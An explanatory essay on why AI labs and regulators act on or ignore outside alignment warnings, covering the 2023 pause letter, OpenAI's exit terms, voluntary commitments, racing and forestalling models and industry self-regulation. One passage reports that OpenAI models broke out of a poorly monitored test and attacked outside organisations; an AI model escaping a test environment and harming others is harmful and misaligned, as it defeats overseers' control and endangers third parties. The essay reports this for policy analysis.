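# Why AI labs and regulators answer or ignore outside warnings about AI alignment

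## What outsiders ask of AI labs and regulators, and what each stands to gain or lose

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, employees and legislators have made many safety requests to the companies that build the most capable AI systems and the governments that oversee them, and the answers have varied widely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *The Pause Letter* by the institute's Aguirre (2024). Six months later, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the work was "still charging ahead". OpenAI responded much faster in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to give up the right to criticise the company for life or risk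 losing shares they had already earned. Willison (2024) quoted the report on 17 May. On 23 May OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

A pause would have delayed the labs' work by months, while rewriting an exit contract cost OpenAI very little money. That probably explains much of the difference in response, but the two requests also differed in who made them and who else was angry at the time.

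### The basic terms

A lab here is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. That last condition makes alignment hard to demonstrate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts most AI research, which has to show what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what nobody can make the system do. On that view, a test score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. So arguments about warnings rarely end quickly, because a lab can point to the tests its model passed and a critic can reply that the tests missed the case that matters.

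Labs publish two kinds of document about the risks of their models. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks have contained a pause clause, a promise to stop training or release if the lab cannot keep risks below a stated level. A system card, which some labs call a model card, accompanies a new model and reports its tests and risks. Labs write these cards themselves but often cite outside tests, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes.

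A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty. The standard example is the set of eight commitments that the White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024, which range from testing models for dangerous abilities to marking AI-generated images. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a company can fall short of such a promise by carrying out only part of it, carrying it out in a way nobody can verify, or announcing that it is taking part without changing anything.

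### What outsiders ask for, by cost

The easiest request for a lab to meet is to publish a document, such as a safety framework, a system card or an account of how it keeps its promises. Writing one takes some staff time, but the greater drawback is that critics and lawyers can hold the company to what it published. Labs also have some good reasons for secrecy. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may, for security reasons, keep quiet about how it protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

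A lab has more to lose when outsiders ask it to test something, because tests use computing power and expert time, and a bad result can delay a release. Brundage and colleagues describe the conflict of interest inside a lab, where managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date.

One proposal is for labs to accept outside audits, which it divides into four levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The proposal recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Full access would include training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Audits cost more at each level, and a lab that volunteers bears costs that rivals avoid by abstaining.

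A lab would lose more by slowing down or stopping than by granting any other request, though how much it would lose depends on the wording. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which has almost 65,000 signatures according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 lab employees signed in July 2026, asks for much less. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. A lab can support that without changing anything it does this year.

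Publishing a pause clause also requires little of a lab until the clause's condition is met and the lab has to give up a lot to honour it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to seven outside experts, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed their pause clauses by July 2026. The experts graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and several share the institute's worries about advanced AI, so their judgement of how much the changes matter is open to dispute. The changes are still what one would expect if labs respond to warnings according to what they stand to lose.

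### Five grades of response

Responses to an outside proposal fall into five grades, from weakest to strongest:

- Silence: the recipient gives no answer. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond to the institute's 2026 survey on safety, Axios reported.
- Acknowledgement: the recipient agrees in public that the concern is real and commits to nothing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did this in July 2026 when he told reporters about "the need to pace" AI, a remark quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
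- Promise: the recipient states what it will do, as the companies did in the White House commitments.
- Changed practice: the recipient does something differently and outsiders can see it, as when OpenAI took the non-disparagement language out of its exit paperwork.
- Binding rule: a legislature or regulator creates a legal duty. California did so with SB 53, the first law to require incident reports about frontier models, according to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

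The scale measures how firmly the recipient is bound, by its own commitments or by a government, not how much safer anyone is. Rost points out that SB 53's reporting duty gives nobody authority over whether a lab may release a model. A quiet change in a lab's testing could matter more than a narrow law. Responses can also move back down the scale, as the pause clauses did.

### What moves a lab

Customers give labs a commercial reason to care about safety. Businesses that build products on a lab's model bear costs when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formally models how much a profit-seeking lab then invests in safety. This incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the customer, unless the customer has to pay for that harm too. Buyers also struggle to tell a safe model from a well-marketed one, so less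 cautious developers can make the same claims while spending less, as Brundage and colleagues argue.

Some customers want fewer limits on how they can use AI. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

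Staff have leverage because skilled researchers are hard to replace and can leave, sometimes publicly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his departure in September 2026 during the argument over a slowdown (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). This leverage has limits. Three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

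Investors push labs toward both speed and caution. Frontier models cost so much that labs depend on outside money, and people who have put in billions want products on schedule. Axios estimated in July 2026 that expectations about AI underpinned roughly 40% of the stock market. But investors also lose money in scandals and accidents, and Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to attract capital. In ordinary times the pressure for speed is probably stronger, because investors know when a launch is due but not whether an accident will happen.

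A lab that is sued risks paying damages and having its documents exposed. The threat of damages is weaker when a plaintiff would struggle to show what caused the harm. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for example, courts would be unlikely under present rules to hold developers liable for harms that arise from many AI systems interacting.

The threat of legislation can lead companies to make promises before any law exists. Forestalling is when a company regulates itself to make a stricter law less likely. The 2023 commitments are consistent with forestalling, because the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. But a company that sincerely wanted regulation could have signed the same statement.

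Fear of losing to rivals can also push a lab to race, meaning to develop AI faster than it would choose to if its rivals were bound by the same limit. "Pacing the Frontier", written by lab employees, cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab can slow down alone. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the labs might be safer if all slowed, but any one that slows by itself loses. American labs say the same about China. The remedy would be a limit that binds every competing lab at once, and by September 2026 several lab leaders were publicly asking for outside restraint of this kind. An observer can't easily tell whether such a request is sincere, because a leader with no intention of slowing down could also make it, knowing that a common limit was unlikely to arrive soon.

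Leaders' own beliefs also matter, and they vary considerably. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of existential risk "complete B.S." Hassabis and Pichai work for the same corporation, so commercial position alone does not seem to determine what leaders say about risk.

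### What moves a regulator or politician

An official can grant only what the law allows. Rost compares the powers of several bodies. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device that uses AI and withdraw its authorisation. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ministers set up in 2023 to test the most advanced models, cannot compel a lab to disclose anything, make it change a model or block a release. The European Union's AI Act includes a power to withdraw systems that break the rules, but that power depends on national authorities, and by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the bodies the law requires.

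Regulators are also constrained because much of the expertise is in the labs. Developers often keep control of key information, according to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, CADE's summary of an international scientific assessment. Some experts also move back to the labs. Jasmine Wang, one of the three employees OpenAI fired, led a team at the British institute before returning to the company in 2025. A regulator who wants to check a warning may therefore have nobody to ask except the company the warning is about.

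Politicians also risk blame whether or not they regulate AI. If an AI system causes visible harm, voters will ask why nobody prevented it. If a rule slows the industry, voters may blame the politician for lost growth, and opponents will say that the country has fallen behind China. Before an accident, the second risk is larger, because a harm that has not happened has no victims for the public to see. This fits the history of other industries. Brundage and colleagues note that rigorous oversight of products such as cars, aircraft and food often began only after major disasters.

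Salience, or how much attention the public and press are paying to an issue, matters because of elections. In the months after the 2023 pause letter, voters repeatedly told pollsters that they were worried about AI, and the White House sought commitments from companies. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Altman about OpenAI's exit terms after the press had made the terms notorious. Elections can also undo a response, as when a new US administration revoked the previous one's federal AI safety requirements in January 2025.

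### Why motives are hard to establish

People rarely record why they gave in to a demand, and their later explanations tend to flatter them. OpenAI said that the language of its exit terms did not "reflect our values or the company we want to be", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to employees' shares. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. They may not have read what they signed, but the signatures are better evidence of what they knew than the statements made afterwards. Sometimes even what happened is disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said that the team remained, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

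Campaigners are interested parties too. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, but he has a strong motive to believe that his institute's work is effective.

Ignored proposals are harder still to study because they leave few traces. Rost notes that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a lab refuses to let the British institute test an unreleased model. Two OpenAI employees warned executives by email about poor monitoring of tests, months before the company's models broke out of a test and attacked outside organisations. The public learned of the emails only after the attacks, from a New York Times report that appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Had nothing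 gone wrong, the emails would probably have stayed private. The public record therefore overrepresents warnings that succeeded or that events later bore out, and it is mostly missing those that a lab ignored and that turned out to be mistaken.

A change that follows a demand may also have another cause. In the weeks when OpenAI dropped its exit terms, it also faced a complaint from the actor Scarlett Johansson about a voice in its chatbot, and reports that it had denied a safety team the computing power it had promised (Fortune (2024)). Either could have made executives more eager to end at least one dispute. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose whether they did anything differently because of their White House commitments. Rost acknowledges that six cases can reveal a pattern but not its cause.

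Internal messages are the evidence that comes closest to recording a motive. In the OpenAI emails, executives replied to the two employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. They gave this reason in private, before anyone knew there would be a scandal. Still, this is one exchange, known to the public through journalists, and managers also choose their words when writing to subordinates. Court cases can reveal more. The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI put hundreds of pieces of evidence before a jury (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), although the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

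Timing is useful evidence when it is known to the day. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), Vox published on a Friday in May 2024, Altman apologised the next day, executives took questions from staff the following Wednesday, and OpenAI confirmed the release of former employees on the Thursday. Events this close together are unlikely to be a coincidence, but their timing doesn't show how much was due to angry staff and how much to bad press, because both came in the same week.

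Comparing similar firms can rule out some explanations. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their White House commitments. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI and averaged 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Membership may improve conduct, or companies that already do more (or publish more) may be more likely to join. The Statement on Superintelligence allows a narrower comparison. By November 2025, six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed it, but none of those companies' leaders had, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The chief executive of z.AI, a Chinese competitor, did sign, so competition alone cannot explain why the American leaders did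 not. But signing takes little effort, and it is weak evidence of what z.AI would give up if a prohibition became a real possibility.

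## Economic and political models of when warnings are heeded

A lab's managers can believe a warning and still ignore it, because the lab may lose a great deal by acting on it, while most of the harm from ignoring it would fall on other people. Economists have modelled this problem for AI since at least 2013, and political scientists have studied similar choices in older industries. Their models differ mainly in which loss or gain they treat as decisive.

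### A worked decision

Suppose an outside tester tells a lab that its next model has a flaw with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Fixing the flaw would cost $20 million and delay the launch by two months. These figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

If the lab acts, it expects to gain $40 million of goodwill from customers and recruits. It also thinks that acting would lower the chance of a new law by 10 percentage points. The law would cost it $500 million, so the lower chance is worth $50 million. The expected damage from the flaw is $200 million (1% of $20 billion), but the lab would bear only 15% of that, or $30 million, through lawsuits and lost business. The benefits of acting total $120 million. The work would cost $20 million, and losing two months of its lead over rivals would cost $160 million, at $80 million a month, which brings the total cost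 to $180 million. Acting would leave the lab $60 million worse off, so it ignores the warning.

The repair is well worth making for society as a whole. It avoids $200 million of expected damage for $20 million of work, and much of the lab's lost lead is a gain to its rivals.

| Change to the example | Benefits ($m) | Costs ($m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 180 | Ignore |
| The lab thinks the harm is twice as likely | 150 | 180 | Ignore |
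| Acting lowers the chance of the law by 25 points, not 10 | 195 | 180 | Act |
| The lab would bear half the damage, not 15% | 190 | 180 | Act |
| The repair takes one month, not two | 120 | 100 | Act |
| A rule delays every rival equally | 70 | 20 | Act |

In the last row the lab gains nothing from averting a law, because the law already exists, but it also loses no lead.

Persuading the lab that the danger is real may not be enough, because the lab would have to think the harm three times as likely just to break even. If this model is right, labs whose leaders publicly agree with a warning should be no more willing than sceptical labs to grant a request that would delay them by months. The 15% share is also too high for the largest disasters, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

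### Racing

Researchers have built several models to explain where the lost lead, the largest number in the example, comes from. The standard simple model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

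A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each cuts safety until a further small cut would add as much risk as it adds to the team's chance of winning. Each team's safety level is then s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose s = 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, s rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

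In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. This suggests that a lab is more likely to heed a warning that would slow it down when it has a comfortable lead than when a rival has just caught up.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But people playing a simplified game may not behave like a company's board.

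The prospect of a catastrophe that ruins everyone may not deter labs from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a rival's failure would ruin a lab anyway, the lab gains no protection by waiting, so the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice between racing and waiting. This argument depends on the winner taking everything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the wider claim that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A lab that expects its rivals to respond to its own pace has at least some reason to slow down.

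### The value of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds labs up. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps a business and one also wins a large commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early.

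Delay is useful because safety researchers keep learning, so labs know more about how to control each level of capability when they reach it. Gan measures this benefit as the "value of a month", V = H′(x)/τ(x). H is the cumulative hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. H′(x) is how much a little more research changes it, and τ(x) is how many months that research saves. A value of 1% means that one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

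A lab accepts another month of delay only if V is above some hurdle, which Gan derives as follows.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together and someone still wins the prize. Delay only postpones profits, which Gan discounts at a rate, r, of 0.25% a month, so the hurdle is also 0.25%.

A lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the hazard but bears the full cost of delaying its profits. V must therefore be three times as high, or 0.75%, before delay is worthwhile for that lab.

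A lab that slows down alone also reduces its chance of winning the prize, which raises the hurdle by κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, this adds 7.5 percentage points. The full hurdle for a racing lab is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

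In the model, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint profits nearly halts capability research, cutting its share of computing power to 0.06%. This stretches the takeoff period to 69 months, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6% and would be in the interest of the labs' own shareholders. A milder common rule that delays completion by at most 12 months lowers the chance only to 47%.

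If one lab alone adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same limit would bring if it bound every lab. Spending more on safety also helps much less without a common rule. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs offset part of the gain by increasing capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule, it falls to 4.1%.

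The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then chose κ so that racing labs would pick that share. The model's own results are the 69 months and the comparison between one lab's restraint and everyone's, and their reliability depends on these inputs.

The fit fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous. When the fit fails, no value of κ would lead racing labs to put 50% of their computing power into capability research, but they may still race. With a nine-month takeoff and the original κ, they put in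 95%. At a 25% chance of catastrophe the fit holds, but the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

The most important assumption is probably that safety knowledge grows with time. If it doesn't, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, V is negative, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. A critic who thinks safety researchers can learn little until more capable models exist should therefore give the 69 months little weight.

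If Gan is broadly right, labs will agree to measures that don't slow them down, such as audits, reports and safety spending, but will promise to slow down only if their rivals do too. The White House accord of September 2026, which leaves labs' speed alone, and the weakened pause clauses both fit this prediction. If a lab with close rivals slowed down alone for many months, at real cost, that would be strong evidence against it.

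### When a warning speeds up a rival

Competitors who hear a public warning about a dangerous capability also learn that somebody has built it, but these models assume that warnings have no effect on competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding (2026) uses this episode to motivate a model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, but acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

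In the model, a lab finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders patch the weakness, but it also gives a rival a hint about the lab's progress, because advanced projects produce such findings more often. The rival then either keeps to its plan or speeds up.

A warning can set off a chase only if q, the chance that a lab with such a finding is in fact advanced, is greater than u, how confident the rival must be of this for hurrying to be worthwhile. Ding defines u as (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L), where c is the cost of hurrying and h is the extra risk of hurrying now that the danger is confirmed. The rival gains v_H from hurrying if the first lab is advanced and v_L if it is not. In Ding's example, c and h are both 3, v_H is 10 and v_L is 0, so u is 60%. Since q is 70%, a warning can start a chase even though the rival fully accepts that the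 danger is real. If h were 5, u would be 80% and the rival would keep to its planned pace.

The labs furthest ahead lose the most when rivals try to catch up, so they withhold warnings more often. Rivals know this, so they treat each warning as weaker evidence that a lab is ahead and try to catch up only some of the time.

Warnings still lower the risk of an accident when a lab's only reward for speaking is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a lab would pay to verify its finding and accept the chance of a chase only if patching removed more risk than the chase added. Warnings are no longer certain to lower risk when the lab also gains something else by publishing, such as publicity or a subsidy. In Ding's example, a small reward of this kind lowers risk further by drawing out warnings that labs would have withheld. With a large reward, every warning starts a chase,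 and accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn at all. In one version of the example, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the chance of a chase after each public warning from 61% to 8%.

Ding's guarantee does not obviously extend to outsiders. A campaigner or former employee who reveals a lab's result has no lead to lose if a rival speeds up, so their willingness to speak is not evidence that speaking lowers risk on balance. They may still be right to speak, but showing that requires a different argument.

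If the model describes real labs, rivals should bring forward training runs or launches soon after a public warning about a new capability. Testing this requires knowing their original schedules, which labs rarely publish.

### Promises under threat of a law

The benefit of avoiding regulation in the worked decision comes from an older literature. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how companies forestall regulation. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If the companies have already done enough, the further improvement from a law is worth less to citizens than the time and money needed to campaign for it, so they don't campaign. Companies therefore have an incentive to clean up just enough to prevent a campaign, which is usually less than the law would have required.

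The three economists tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They used membership in conservation groups to measure how credible the threat of a law was. Companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater. This is decent evidence that threats matter, although states with many conservationists may also differ in other ways, for example in what customers and employees expect.

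Forestalling regulation can benefit the public. Citizens may get much of what they wanted without a political fight, and Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which everybody gains. But the benefit may not last once the threat of regulation goes away. For AI, the model implies that labs' promises should get stronger as a bill comes close to passing, require less than the bill would, and weaken once the bill dies. A lab that made a promise because it believed in the measure would have no reason to weaken it then.

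### A reputation that firms share

Companies may fear their customers as well as legislators. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes customer backlash in its model of a race between development teams. Teams divide the market according to their speed, so a team that skips precautions gets a larger share. But with some probability outsiders find out, customers reject the product, and the team earns nothing from that round. The penalty works only if outsiders can tell which developer was careless.

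Barnett and King argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that firms in an industry share a reputation much as fishermen share a fishery, so one firm's error damages the rest. They cite an earlier finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry. Every firm then wants the industry to improve but is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

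The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

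In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used official pollution reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996 to compare members with non-members. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm. They were more confident that it hadn't helped members improve faster.

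Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found less favourable results for the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They estimated that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

Yet members could apparently protect their shared reputation, as the industry wanted, without reducing pollution any faster than the companies that stayed out. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up its programme. King and Lenox suggest this was possible because a trade association, unlike a fishing community that has to protect actual fish, can work on what people think.

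Self-regulation may work better when an outsider can punish cheating. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety body, which had a powerful government regulator behind it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King adds that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

For AI, this research predicts that after a scandal at one lab, several labs will make joint promises, and that without outside checks the labs that join will improve no faster than those that don't. Frontier Model Forum members scored high on the White House commitments, but these scores can't confirm or refute the prediction because they rest on public evidence, which a body concerned with reputation would improve first.

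### Regulators and politicians

Agencies have reputations to protect as well. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed this idea in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1960s one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative later found to have caused severe birth defects in other countries. The episode made the agency famous for protecting the public, which helped it gain power over drug companies. Its reputation also gave officials a reason to be cautious. If an agency approves a drug that kills people, the public can see the victims and knows whom to blame, whereas few of the people who would have benefited from a good drug ever find out that the agency delayed it.

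This caution depends on the power to approve or refuse releases. An AI agency that cannot block a release has not approved it, so the agency can more easily deny blame for an accident. It may worry more about losing the labs' cooperation, which its technical standing depends on. An agency with a veto is therefore likely to respond to warnings about possible harm, while one without a veto is likely to act mainly when a visible failure makes people doubt its competence.

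Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, explains business influence by salience, or how much attention voters pay to an issue. Most voters ignore takeover rules, so politicians gain little by mastering the subject and defer to managers, who know it well and care about it intensely. Lobbying, expertise and seats on informal working groups work best when an issue gets little attention. When it becomes prominent, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and these advantages shrink.

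On Culpepper's account, the same AI safety proposal would do better soon after a widely reported harm than in a quiet month, and industry would regain influence later, when officials settle technical details that few people follow. This account is hard to distinguish from the forestalling model when public attention also makes a law more likely. The two predict different behavior when attention is high but no law is in prospect. A lab then has no law to forestall, but it still has a reason to act if it fears for its reputation.

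Industry can also influence what officials believe. Scholars call this capture when the resulting policy serves the industry at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned funding or influencing academic research, and nine mentioned controlling information. These are informed opinions about how companies influence policy, and they don't measure how much influence companies have.

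If capture is common, we would expect rules to move towards the labs' stated positions during drafting, especially on points where only the labs have the relevant information. But honest persuasion would produce much the same pattern. A company that argues a testing requirement can't work may be protecting its profits, or it may be right, or both. It is more telling when officials dropped a requirement that labs had called impractical even though one of the labs was already meeting it.

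## The 2023 call for a pause and the voluntary promises that followed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, covering every major developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

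Labs and independent experts would use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the rules had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very demanding standard given how hard alignment is to demonstrate. The signatories also asked for measures that would not have stopped a training run that spring, such as new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

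The letter left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined. The Future of Life Institute suggested a limit on the computing power used in a training run, a rough proxy for the resulting model's capability, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March. It stressed that the pause would leave most AI research and all existing products alone and affect only a very small number of companies.

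The pause would not have affected those companies equally. OpenAI would have had to stop training more powerful models, while labs that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have kept training until they did. The institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It also believed that the labs would like a pause but felt unable to take one while their rivals kept going, so it asked all of them at once.

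Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Kahn (2023) reported that by 29 March it had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, best known for an image generator. Some early signatures were fake, because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check names. The institute's May list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers, one of whom had co-founded the institute. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

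### How labs and governments replied

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, responded within days. When a podcast interviewer asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on, and that "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI did not immediately reply.

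Pichai gave the reason that the racing models predict. But the signatories had asked every lab to pause together, not just Google, and had asked governments to step in if the labs didn't. Pichai could have said that Google would pause if its rivals did, but he did not say so in the remarks that Mollman reports.

Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 13 April, about three weeks after the letter's date. He agreed with parts of it but complained that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Business Insider. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety before releasing it. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

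If that was accurate, OpenAI was not then doing the main thing the signatories wanted it to stop. A formal promise to wait six months might have required fairly little change to its plans, but Altman still didn't make one. He may have wanted to stay free to start early if a rival caught up, he may not have wanted outsiders to set OpenAI's training schedule, or he may have thought the proposal was bad. His public remarks are consistent with all three explanations.

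In February 2023, OpenAI had already written that "at some point" it might be important for developers to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced ones to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories quoted this and replied that the point had arrived. OpenAI had not said when that point would come or how to recognise it, so it could keep agreeing with the principle without ever having to act.

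On the five-grade scale, the labs' answers to the pause request ranged from silence to acknowledgement.

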